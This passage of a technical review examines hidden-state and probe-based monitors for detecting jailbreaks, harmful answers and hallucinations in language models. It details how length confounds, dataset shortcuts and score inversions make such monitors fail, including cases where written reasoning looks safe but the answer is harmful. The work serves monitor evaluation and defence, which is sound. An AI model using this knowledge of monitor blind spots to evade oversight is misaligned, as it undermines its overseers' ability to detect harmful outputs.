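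Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this arrangement on 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks. They used a CUSUM to choose which prompts to send to Llama Guard, which cut the number of calls by 42%. The combination had an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.81 when Llama Guard checked every prompt. Llama Guard alone had a precision of 0.77, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same true- and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 0.8%, so prompts flagged by Llama Guard might still need another check, such as human review.

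## Response length and backward rankings

Long responses give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm, and length can also inflate its AUROC. If anomalous responses tend to be longer than normal ones, any score that grows with length ranks them higher. Controlling for length can also reveal that some distance scores rank anomalies as more normal than the normal examples, even when the underlying features can separate the two groups.

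### How length gets into a score

Suppose normal and anomalous tokens behave identically, so there is nothing to detect. Token scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Hidden states vary independently around a fixed centre in many dimensions, and each step between them has a length of about 1. The usual summaries still depend on the number of tokens:

| | 25 tokens | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
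|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 24 | 99 | 399 |
| Highest token score, on average | 1.97 | 2.51 | 2.97 |
| Standard deviation of the mean score | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Net change divided by path length | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |

Sums such as path length grow with every token. Maxima rise slowly with length, but the effect on AUROC is large. If anomalous responses have 400 tokens, normal ones have 100, and no token is abnormal, the highest of the 500 scores in a pair is equally likely to fall on any token. It therefore falls in the anomalous response 80% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.8.

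The mean score varies less for longer responses, so a strict threshold mostly flags short ones, even though the AUROC is still 0.5 here. A threshold of 0.3 flags 6.7% of the 25-token responses and 0.1% of the 100-token ones. Mean pooling of hidden states has a similar effect. The squared distance of the average state from the centre is proportional to 1/T, so a distance score tends to rank short responses as more anomalous. Unmasked padding lowers reconstruction error for short responses, and a fixed-size code raises it for long ones.

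Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that length distorts real token trajectories too. They recorded hidden states at every tenth token while six reasoning-trained models and five ordinary ones worked on 1,500 programming, maths and logic problems. Their main measure was directness, or net change divided by path length. Harder problems tended to have less direct trajectories, but they also had longer responses. After the researchers removed the part of directness predicted by the logarithm of length, harder problems had more direct trajectories in the reasoning-trained models. The median rank correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 in programming, 0.26 in logic and only 0.05 in maths. For the ordinary models it was −0.04, 0.24 and −0.11. The study concerns difficulty rather than anomalies, but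 it means that a movement score not corrected for length can show a trend in the wrong direction.

### Labels that depend on length

Length can also bias the labels used to test a detector. Many hallucination tests mark an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. One measure of this overlap, ROUGE-L F1, is twice the number of words that match in order, divided by the total number of words in both texts. If the reference has two words and the answer is a twelve-word sentence containing both in the same order, the score is 4/14, or 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.3, the sentence counts as a hallucination, although the two words alone would score 1.

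Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when such errors matter. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling errors are otherwise unrelated to the detector's score, their formula simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

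With a and b both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.8 becomes 0.74. The distance between AUROC and chance (0.5) shrinks by the same factor for every detector, so the better detector still has the higher AUROC. It may not if the labelling errors and the detector's score both depend on response length. In the extreme case, where all long answers and no others are labelled wrong, a detector that counts tokens has a perfect AUROC.

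Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty scores under seven labelling methods, on four models and four question sets. Counting tokens or characters was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text embeddings, but it came last when a language model judged the answers. Language-model judgements also agreed more closely with human raters than the other labelling methods did, on 450 sampled answers. The prompts asked for a single brief sentence, so these results may not carry over to long reasoning.

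Better labels don't completely remove the effect of length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also used a language model as judge, and the number of tokens in a single answer still had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. Eigenscore, which measures how much hidden states vary across ten answers to the same question, scored 0.75 and 0.69, so it did no better than length on Mistral. Its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

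### Comparing texts of similar length

Length matching tests whether a score still works when length can't help. Saghir uses this version:

1. Sort all the texts by token count and divide them into about ten ranges with similar numbers of texts.
2. Discard any range that contains only one class.
3. In each remaining range, randomly keep equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts.
4. Compute AUROC on everything kept, and average the result over five random selections.

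Suppose 80 of 100 normal texts are short and 20 are long, while 20 of 100 anomalies are short and 80 are long. A score that only ranks long texts above short ones has an AUROC of 0.80. Matching the classes by length keeps 20 normal texts and 20 anomalies in each length range, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

Matching also discards 120 of the 200 texts in this example, so the result describes a different population. Matching can't show how a detector performs at lengths where only one class occurs, and lengths can still differ within a range. A drop in AUROC after matching doesn't prove that length caused the original result, because the discarded texts may also differ in topic or source.

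Unusual length may also be a real symptom. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that output length predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.965 on one benchmark. The grading required an exact match with the right answer after normalising its format, so it did not inherently favour short responses. Matching responses by length would remove this information, which a real monitor could use. The proper purpose of matching is to test whether a complicated score adds anything to a token count.

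Gjølbye and colleagues controlled for length with regression, which keeps every response but assumes a particular relationship between length and the score. They also checked several alternatives, including length-matched comparisons.

Scoring the same number of tokens from every response is simpler. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) predicted correctness from the shape of token trajectories in models of three sizes. The first 64 tokens gave AUROCs of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84, compared with 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 for complete responses. Total length can't directly explain the 64-token results. However, the study used only 86 questions with three attempts each, and most questions had attempts that were all right or all wrong, so the classifier may partly have recognised difficult questions.

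Another option is to keep the end of each response. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this with a model's token-by-token confidence, padding shorter responses at the start and masking the padding. This approach suits signals that appear near the answer, but it can't be used while the model is still generating the response.

Some detectors lose little under these controls. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a linear probe to find claims that a response's source documents don't support. The probe's input is the average hidden state of a separate model that is given the documents and the finished response. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses with human labels, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 overall and 0.881 when responses were compared only with others in the same tenth of the length distribution.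 Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) used changes in hidden states between reasoning steps to predict correctness, and the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847 after length balancing. The number of steps alone gave 0.649.

### Saghir's tests on input text

Saghir's study applies length matching to several scores at once. Its four main tasks are to detect toxic messages to chatbots (ToxicChat), jailbreak prompts (Jailbreak), hateful tweets (HateSpeech) and spam text messages (Spam). The main model is Qwen3-0.6B.

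Saghir's own detector describes each text with nine numbers:

- Five measure how much the hidden states change direction from layer to layer.
- Two measure how the spread of the tokens' states changes across the layers.
- Two compare the directions and sizes of the attention and MLP outputs.

The score is the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from their reference mean. Saghir chose the nine from 21 candidates using labelled development data, then fixed them before testing on separate confirmation data from the same sources.

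The study also adapts three published methods to input text. D²HScore combines the spread of the token states with drift through the layers, TV-Score follows changes in distance from the reference through the layers, and CED compares a text's distance from the reference with those of selected normal texts. These are the AUROCs on the development data before and after matching:

| Task | D²HScore | TV-Score | CED | Saghir's distance |
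|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.566 → 0.520 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Jailbreak | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| HateSpeech | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.561 → 0.573 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

Matching texts by length took the adapted D²HScore from excellent to almost useless on Spam, where the spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the normal ones. TV-Score improved there from 0.528 to 0.805, so matching can also reveal a signal that length differences had hidden. But for Saghir's distance score, matching kept only 30% of the usable Spam texts and 43% of the Jailbreak texts. The adaptations also score prompts instead of generated answers, so they don't directly test the published versions.

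Saghir's distance worked on Jailbreak and Spam but ranked ToxicChat and HateSpeech backwards, and both patterns remained after matching texts by length. On the confirmation data, the length-matched AUROC was 0.657 for Jailbreak, 0.742 for Spam, 0.457 for ToxicChat and 0.444 for HateSpeech. Only the success on Spam and the reversal on HateSpeech are firm, because the 95% intervals for Jailbreak and ToxicChat included 0.5. Jailbreak also had only 18 matched texts per class.

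A linear classifier trained with labels on the same nine features scored 0.656 on ToxicChat and 0.644 on HateSpeech. A curve fitted to the distance alone, also with labels, scored only 0.537 and 0.547. Reducing the nine features to one distance therefore seems to have lost much of the useful information.

Several checks suggest that the reversal isn't specific to one setup. Across the five models tested, with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, 19 of 20 development results stayed on the same side of chance, and the other was exactly 0.500. Choosing the features without using the labels of the task being tested left all four directions unchanged. The reversal also appeared in two new collections, with an AUROC of 0.467 for toxic comments on news sites and 0.435 for ironic tweets. An earlier test on the news comments had been inconclusive.

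This reversal is not a general rule, however. Saghir re-examined ten earlier evaluations and found no other clear reversal. The distance scored clearly above chance in five of them, including prompt injections (0.711) and encyclopedia topics (0.792), and the other five were inconclusive.

A nearest-neighbour score on the average final-layer state, which doesn't follow the layers, has the same problem. It did even worse on ToxicChat, at 0.302, but better than the trajectory distance on Spam (0.891) and on six other tests involving topics and user requests.

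### Centre and spread

A distance score can rank anomalies backwards when their centre is far from the reference but the anomalies are tightly clustered. The reason is the same identity that relates mean token scores to the score of the mean vector, applied here to a group of texts. Let z be the feature vector of a text from some group, with mean ν and covariance C. Let μ be the reference mean and P the inverse of the reference covariance. Splitting the difference from the reference into two parts gives

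z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ)

Substituting this into the squared distance (z − μ)ᵀP(z − μ) produces a term for each part and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because z − ν does. What remains is

average squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC)

The first term comes from the group's centre and the second from its spread. In the second term, tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The identity holds for any distribution with finite variance.

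In one dimension, let normal examples have centre 0 and variance 1, and anomalies have centre 0.5 and variance 0.25. The average squared distance from the reference mean, 0, is 0 + 1 = 1 for normal examples and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for anomalies. The anomalies are therefore closer to the reference mean on average, even though their centre is farther from it. If both groups follow normal distributions, scoring by distance gives an AUROC of about 0.41, while scoring by the raw value, which a linear classifier could use, gives about 0.67.

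The difference between the two groups splits the same way in Saghir's confirmation data, where positive numbers mean that anomalies had the larger value:

| Task | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| HateSpeech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreak | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

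The anomalies' centre was further away in every task. On ToxicChat and HateSpeech, their tighter clustering outweighed this.

More dimensions can make the problem worse, because differences in spread add up across them. With 4,096 dimensions, normal states have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 4,096. If the anomalies have 1% less variance in every direction, their average falls by about 41, and their centre would have to be 6.4 standard deviations from the normal centre to bring it back to 4,096.

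Saghir tested the explanation by moving the anomalies' feature points outwards from their own centre until the two groups had equal spread. The AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat and from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech. On Spam, the anomalies were more spread out than the normal texts, so Saghir moved them inwards instead, and the AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.636. Changing the spread can therefore raise or lower the AUROC. But equalising it didn't clearly improve the ranking on the final test of news comments, and averages can't determine AUROC, which depends on comparisons between individual examples. The procedure also requires knowing which texts are anomalous, so it can't fix a detector in actual use.

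### Choosing which end is suspicious

Reversing a score's sign turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so 0.444 becomes 0.556. Knowing that the sign is wrong requires labelled anomalies, so Saghir counts a detector as semi-supervised if its sign comes from labelled validation data. Choosing signs this way raised the average AUROC over the four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, though the AUROC on ToxicChat was still only 0.543.

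Choosing the sign on the test data is worse, because the reported AUROC can then never be below 0.5. With 20 normal and 20 anomalous examples, a random score would have an average AUROC of about 0.57. An AUROC computed this way can indicate that a score contains information, but it doesn't measure how well a detector would work on new data.

A sign that works for one kind of anomaly may also be wrong for another. Saghir's distance is high for spam and low for hateful tweets, so neither sign works for traffic that contains both. Changing a model's settings can also reverse a score, even when the weights stay the same. Althoubi found that when an 8-billion-parameter model gave its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with extended reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on.

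Without labels, a detector can flag distances that are unusually small as well as unusually large, as Llorente-Saguer's does with angles. Saghir tried a version that learns the usual range of distances from half of the reference set. It raised the news-comment result from 0.468 to 0.502, which is still chance level, but lowered Spam from 0.831 to 0.691 and Jailbreak from 0.748 to 0.666.

All of these tests score input text, and the features mostly describe changes between layers. None of the nine features would change if the stored token states it covers were reordered. Saghir's study is therefore a warning about how to evaluate token trajectories, but it isn't evidence of how well they work. The identity, however, applies to any features that a detector scores by squared distance from a normal mean, including path length or the code of a sequence autoencoder.

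### Shortcuts other than length

Matching for length does not remove other accidental differences. Saghir notes that the harmless prompts and the jailbreaks in the Jailbreak task came from different collections, so a detector could succeed by recognising which collection a prompt came from.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for such shortcuts in six hallucination benchmarks. They report that four of them put answer text in the prompt, including the correct answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a baseline that compares only the wording of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98. DRIFT, their probe for changes in hidden states between layers, scored 0.96. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

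This is good evidence that high scores on HaluEval can come from the way the benchmark is built. The wording baseline is harder to interpret. Its published formula compares the false answer with the reference answer, which gives one number per pair rather than one per response. The baseline also scored 0.77 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat as free of the problem.

The paper evaluates 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on eleven other models. Among the methods that read hidden states, probes trained with labels did best on HaluBench, with AUROCs of about 0.91 on the Llama model. For RAGTruth, the paper's text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods and describes the benchmark as unsolved, but its results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

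Rathmayr and colleagues' result also contradicts that conclusion. They trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a sample of 500 and held out a fifth for testing, leaving about 400 for training. That may have been too few, because DRIFT has 49,164 features on the Llama model. Rathmayr and colleagues' score of 0.894 is somewhat inflated because it pools responses from six models with very different hallucination rates, but their within-model average was still 0.857.

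Hussain and Kantarcioglu also compared DRIFT with a simpler version that joins the layers' average states without taking differences between them. Over twelve models, the simpler version averaged 0.883 on HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DRIFT averaged 0.879 and 0.669. Explicitly measuring change between layers therefore gave no advantage over reading the states directly, at least for a probe trained with labels.

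## Tests of whether token order adds anything

A detector that reads hidden states in order may beat a static one simply because it reads more tokens, has more parameters or learns from more labels. A comparison must hold these factors fixed to show that order itself helps. Most of the results described so far come from comparisons that don't, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 come closer to doing so.

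### Could one hidden state be enough?

Attention gives each hidden state access to every earlier token, so a detector that reads only the latest state still uses information from the whole text so far. A second network that follows the states from token to token might only repeat the model's work. One version of *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026), a safety detector that runs inside the model it monitors, relies on the model's attention for context. It classifies each token's state separately and carries nothing over from one token to the next.

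The argument is incomplete because a state may not keep the information a detector needs. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so a state needs to contain information about an earlier passage only if that information helps with prediction. Even useful information can stay in the earlier states, since the model can retrieve it at later tokens through attention. This fits the suggestion in *Chaos in reason* that a model's effective state is spread across the whole context.

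The size of a hidden state also limits how much of the text it can encode. A state of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each holds 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a single state can't encode an arbitrary text of more than about 3,900 tokens. A detector doesn't need the exact text, but a state late in a long response can't encode all of the text before it.

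*HD-NDEs* (2025) illustrates the problem with a right and a wrong answer to the same question that differ in the middle but end in the same words. When the researchers reduced each hidden state to a single number, the final tokens of the two answers looked almost identical. This is weak evidence, because the full states could still differ in thousands of other directions. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, cites a more telling result. The model's uncertainty about each token identified the first token of a hallucinated passage fairly well (AUROC near 0.8) but was close to chance on the tokens after it.

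A detector that needs to read several hidden states may still not need their order. The token scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 have the same mean and maximum, but their highest means over four consecutive tokens are 3 and 1.5. If every harmful response followed the first pattern and every harmless one the second, this windowed score would have an AUROC of 1, while the mean and maximum would have an AUROC of 0.5. Shuffling the tokens would remove this advantage, because both kinds of response would then be equally likely to have their high scores together, which happens in only 5 of the 70 possible arrangements. But order would be unnecessary if harmful responses contained more high scores than harmless ones. Experiments are needed to find out which case is closer to reality.

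### What a fair comparison needs

All the detectors should use the same responses, layers and labels, and get the same amount of tuning. A series of detectors can then add one advantage at a time:

| Detector | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Small classifier on the last token's state | – |
| Small classifier on the mean or maximum over tokens | More tokens |
| Larger network applied to each token, then pooled | Capacity |
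| Sequence network of the same size, tokens shuffled | A learned way to combine tokens |
| The same sequence network, tokens in order | Order |

The comparison should also include a windowed score. If this simpler method performs as well as the sequence network, token order matters only over short distances and the windowed score is enough.

The shuffling has to happen after the language model has computed the hidden states, because running scrambled text through the model would change the states as well as their order. The sequence network has to be both trained and tested on shuffled states. A network trained on ordered states might do badly on shuffled ones just because the input is unfamiliar.

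Shuffling leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so response length alone can't explain a gap between the ordered and shuffled versions. Comparing a recurrent network with a pooled score still requires responses matched for length, because the network, unlike a mean, can count tokens.

Shuffling hidden states leaves some information about their order, because each state reflects its token's position and the text before it. A powerful enough network could use this to partly recover the original sequence. If performance drops after shuffling, the arrangement was useful to that network. Otherwise, order may have added nothing, the network may have recovered it from the shuffled states, or the network may have been unable to use it even in the original order.

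For live monitoring, the sequence network must also be causal, using only the current token and earlier ones.

### A shuffle test on hallucinated tokens

Itkin ran most of this comparison, but mainly on measurements from outside the model that wrote the text. The data come from RAGTruth, where people labeled unsupported passages in responses based on source documents. About 5.6% of tokens are hallucinated. Each token has 33 features, which cover its overlap with the sources, a separate model's judgement of whether the sources support the sentence, and the token's probability under a small language model.

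The sequence network is a bidirectional GRU, which reads the tokens once forwards and once backwards and combines the results. These are average AUROCs over ten training runs:

| Detector | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 0.730 | – |
| Network on each token, about the GRU's size | 0.765 | 0.035 |
| Bidirectional GRU, tokens shuffled | 0.791 | 0.026 |
| Bidirectional GRU, tokens in order | 0.840 | 0.049 |

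Token order accounts for 0.049 of the total gain of 0.110, or 44%. This is good evidence that order helped on this task, because the last two rows use the same network and features. The exact share is less meaningful, because it depends on which advantages the comparison adds first.

Order helps here because hallucinated tokens come in runs. A token is hallucinated 0.6% of the time when the previous token is supported and 90.2% of the time when the previous token is hallucinated. Strong evidence about one token is therefore evidence about its neighbours. Itkin calculates that knowing the previous token's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the current token's label. A real detector has only imperfect evidence about the previous label, so it can't gain that much.

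Most of the benefit comes from nearby tokens. A convolutional network, which reads only a limited window around each token, scored 0.813, about three-quarters of the way from logistic regression to the ordered GRU. A running average of the one-token network's scores might provide some of the same benefit, but the study doesn't test one.

The task also favours methods that use token order more than many monitoring tasks would. The detector has to identify which tokens are hallucinated, so which tokens are adjacent matters a great deal. A monitor that only has to detect whether a response contains a hallucination could do well by finding the most suspicious token, wherever it occurs.

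The detectors in the lower rows of the table also had some information about token order. Twelve of the 33 features are running averages, changes from the previous token or similar summaries of context, and two others give the token's position in the response. Logistic regression could use all of these, and shuffling moved them along with their tokens. The GRU therefore gained 0.049 from the arrangement of the tokens, in addition to whatever every detector got from the order information in the features.

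Reading in both directions makes a large difference. A GRU that reads only forwards scored 0.802, and one that reads only backwards scored 0.817. The forward-only GRU scored 0.011 higher than the shuffled GRU, but the comparison is uneven because the shuffled GRU reads the whole response. The forward-only GRU also beat the one-token network by 0.037, but without a shuffled forward-only version, it is unclear how much of that gain came from token order. Even the forward-only version couldn't run live as it stands, because one of its features is the token's position relative to the length of the complete response, and the support scores require complete sentences.

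### The same network on hidden states

An appendix applies the bidirectional GRU to hidden states from the models that wrote the responses. It uses four layers, which together give 16,384 numbers per token:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.543 | 0.574 |
| GRU on hidden states | 0.637 | 0.631 |
| GRU on the 33 external features | 0.770 | 0.833 |
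| GRU on both | 0.748 | 0.793 |

The GRU improved on the linear probe by 0.094 for Llama and 0.057 for Mistral, but scored far below the same network given external features. This comparison has no version with shuffled tokens and no one-token network of equal size, so the gain could come from token order, from the other tokens or from the GRU's greater capacity. With the external features, capacity and the other tokens accounted for more than half of the gain.

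A smaller experiment on Llama-2-7B gives a slightly better comparison. When Itkin let the detectors learn how to mix all 32 layers, a deep network that reads one token at a time scored 0.518 and the GRU scored 0.562. The gain of 0.044 is therefore unlikely to come from capacity, but it could still come from access to other tokens, regardless of their order.

Itkin concludes that the models' internal states don't reliably encode whether a token is hallucinated. But the results may understate what the states contain. Adding hidden states to the external features lowered the GRU's score, which points to overfitting, because a network that could ignore unhelpful inputs would have scored the same. Rathmayr and colleagues' linear probe also did much better on RAGTruth, although it judged whole responses and used the hidden states of a separate model.

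Model size might matter as well. According to Itkin, *Detection without correction* (Roy and colleagues, 2026) found that the hallucination signal in a model's activations was concentrated early and emerged only in larger models. If so, tests on 7-billion-parameter models could miss it. A detector also might not need to follow a trajectory to pick up an early signal, since it could use only the positions where the signal appears.

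A sequence network improved results more on attention features than on hidden states. Itkin tried features that record each token's attention to the source documents compared with its attention to the text already generated. With these features from Qwen3-14B, logistic regression scored 0.726 and the GRU 0.838. Again, there was no shuffled version to show where the gain came from.

### Probe scores during reasoning

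Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested trajectories on seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The aim is to predict from the prompt and the written reasoning whether the final answer will be harmful, before the model writes that answer. The method works like this:

1. At each of about a dozen layers, a small network turns every token's hidden state into 256 numbers.
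2. For each of these numbers, the detector keeps the highest value seen since the start of the prompt.
3. A linear formula turns these running maxima into a score for each layer, and a second one combines the layers into a probability of harm, p(t).
4. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reads 55 features of the sequence p(1), …, p(T). They include slopes, the number of peaks, and the ratio of the last value to the highest.

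The static baseline is the final value p(T), whose maxima cover all the tokens and so ignore their order. The earlier values depend on the order. For example, with one number per token, the sequences 3, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 3 have the same final maximum, but their running maxima are 3, 3, 3 and 0, 0, 3. Even a plain average of the running maxima therefore depends on when the high value occurred.

The clearest result is that, among static scores, probes that read the last token scored lower than both mean pooling and maximum pooling in all 28 combinations of the seven models and four kinds of training data. Their average AUROC on the WildGuardTest collection was 0.720, compared with 0.913 for mean pooling and 0.925 for maximum pooling. The last-token and mean-pooling probes used the same kind of classifier, so the comparison between those two is fair.

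The gap between the last-token and mean-pooling probes depends on the training data. When the probes were trained on texts inserted into a fixed template, the last-token probe averaged 0.705 and the mean-pooling probe 0.931. When they were trained on the models' own reasoning, they averaged 0.855 and 0.954. The gap was probably larger with the template partly because the template's last token ends a request to judge the content, whereas the last token in the test ends a piece of reasoning. Reading more tokens still helped when the probes were trained on reasoning, which removes this mismatch, but neither mean nor maximum pooling uses the order of the tokens.

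### When the trajectory classifier helps

Chrabąszcz and colleagues then compared the random forest with the static score in 112 combinations of model, probe training set and test set:

| AUROC of the static score | Combinations | Average change | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 34 | +0.217 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 29 | +0.068 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.80 or above | 49 | 0.000 | 17 | 14 |

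The trajectory classifier helped most where the static score was weak, and on average it made no difference where the static score was strong. Some of this pattern arises because the change is calculated by subtracting the static AUROC from the trajectory classifier's. Even if the trajectory classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 every time, the change would be largest where the static AUROC was lowest.

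The gains are real, but several things other than token order could have produced them, including extra training. The probe learned from templates, with labels taken from existing datasets. The random forest also learned from up to 86,000 sequences labelled with what the monitored model actually did, while the static score didn't use those labels. The paper doesn't include a fair control, which would train a random forest on p(T) alone with the same labels.

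The static score was also sometimes inverted, with an AUROC below 0.5. On the Aegis collection, the static score for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307, while the trajectory classifier scored 0.802. Reversing the static score would have raised it to 0.693, closing 0.386 of the 0.495 gap. Inversion explains little of the gain for Gemma-4-31B, where reversing would have raised the static score only from 0.462 to 0.538, while the trajectory classifier reached 0.835.

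The random forest also cannot simply have learned to reverse the score. It was trained on WildGuardMix data, and on that collection's test set the same Gemma-4-12B probe ranked cases in the right direction, with an AUROC of 0.862. Some other part of the sequence must have carried information that was useful on both collections.

The separation of prompt from reasoning may explain the difference. The static score takes its maxima over both together, so a very harmful prompt can affect it even if the model then reasons its way to a refusal. The 55 features describe the prompt and the reasoning separately, which lets the random forest compare them. A static detector could make the same comparison by pooling each part separately, without using token order within either.

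The choice of static baseline matters too. On WildGuardTest, the two Gemma models gained far more from trajectories than the other five did, but they also had unusually poor results with maximum pooling:

| Model | Static, maximum | Static, mean | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.976 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.817 | 0.903 | 0.961 |

Switching to mean pooling would have provided 0.091 of the 0.114 gain for Gemma-4-12B and 0.086 of the 0.144 gain for Gemma-4-31B. On the other five models, the trajectory classifier improved on the maximum by only 0.005 to 0.020.

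The trajectory classifier also had no clear advantage over the static score when the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, which is where hidden states would be most valuable to a monitor. Among 508 such cases, with thresholds that flagged 5% of safe responses, the static score caught 38.4% and the trajectory classifier 42.1%. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Length could also contribute. Chrabąszcz and colleagues removed the number of reasoning tokens from the features, but other features still reflect it. Longer sequences have room for more peaks, and the same rise of 0.5 gives a slope of 0.001 per token over 500 tokens but only 0.0002 over 2,500.

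### Maths errors and a change of dataset

The same study predicted whether models would answer maths problems correctly, using school-level problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. When the random forest was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it did no better than the static score for the five Qwen and Llama models, and it did substantially worse on GSM8K.

The two Gemma models did improve on GSM8K, with AUROC gains of 0.243 and 0.566. The larger gain is possible only if the static AUROC was at most 0.434, which means that model's static score ranked answers in the wrong order more often than not.

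Within MATH, the method worked somewhat better. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the random forest on six categories of problem and tested it on the seventh. It beat the static score in 38 of 49 cases, by 0.063 on average. Only eight cases were significant after correction for multiple tests, and seven of those came from Gemma-4-12B. The random forest was again trained on correctness labels, which the static score did not use.

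An earlier draft of the paper reached more favourable conclusions about maths transfer. It trained and tested the random forest on parts of the same evaluation set and reported the best of three classifiers in each case. Together, these choices made the trajectory features look better than the static score for the Qwen and Llama models, but the static score does better when the training data is separate.

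The timing of the signal also casts doubt on whether the course of the reasoning matters much for maths. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.857 with the prompt and the first 5% of the reasoning, and 0.842 with all of the reasoning. It may mostly have been detecting hard questions. For harmful answers, the AUROC rose from 0.906 to 0.944 as the classifier received more of the reasoning, but a static score could also benefit from the extra tokens.

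### Four ways to combine tokens

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared four rules for combining tokens, with the same layer and the same labelled training conversations for each. They tested them on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B, first after the response was complete and then as it was being generated:

| Rule | AUROC, complete response | Harmful responses caught live | Typical point of first alarm | Safe responses flagged live |
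|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling average | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Learned attention weights | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |

For complete responses, the mean, which ignores token order, did best, though the differences are small. The last token also did well, unlike in the reasoning experiments. Here it came at the end of the text the probe evaluated, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues used their probes to predict an answer the model hadn't written yet.

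During generation, the rolling average beat the mean on every measure. It caught slightly more harmful responses, raised the alarm about twice as early and flagged about a fifth as many safe responses. Detection rates are normally hard to compare when false-alarm rates differ, but here the rolling average did better on both. This is good evidence for concentrating on recent tokens in a live monitor.

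The comparison doesn't show whether token order affects the verdict, because it leaves out the highest single-token score, which ignores order and can also react immediately. In the long-prompt tests by Kramár and colleagues, adding up the highest single-token scores did about as well as using windows, provided the probe had been trained on windows.

Qwen3Guard, which reads the text, was better at detection than any of the probes, with an AUROC of 0.996. It caught 94.8% of harmful responses live, typically 3% of the way through, but it flagged 5.8% of safe responses, more than the rolling average did. It needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as the rolling probe.

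*PGuard* compares its one-token version with two versions that have memory. One keeps running averages of the hidden states at several speeds and uses attention to combine them with the current state. The other is a GRU that updates its memory c(t) at each token of the response and adds it to the current token's features:

z(t) = c(t) + W x(t)

Here x(t) is the compressed state of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and z(t) is the input to a classifier. The whole prompt is available at once, and the GRU version pools its tokens with learned weights instead of processing them in order. It uses the result as the GRU's starting memory.

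*PGuard* reports that the versions with memory detected unsafe responses better than the one-token version, on text and on tasks with images. A version that pools the response the same way as the prompt would show whether the GRU benefits from order or only from remembering earlier tokens. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the one-token version added less than 1.3% to response time and the versions with memory added less than 2.4%.

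### Neural differential equations

*HD-NDEs* treats hidden states as points on a continuous path and trains a classifier on labelled true and false statements. It first reduces each last-layer state to 1,024 numbers and draws a smooth curve Y through them. One version, called a controlled differential equation, then changes an internal state z as the curve moves:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫ f(s, z(s)) dY(s)

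The integral runs from 0 to t, and f is a trained network that determines how z responds to each movement of the curve. This is a continuous counterpart of a recurrent network. The order of the states matters because the response to each movement depends on the current z, which earlier movements have changed.
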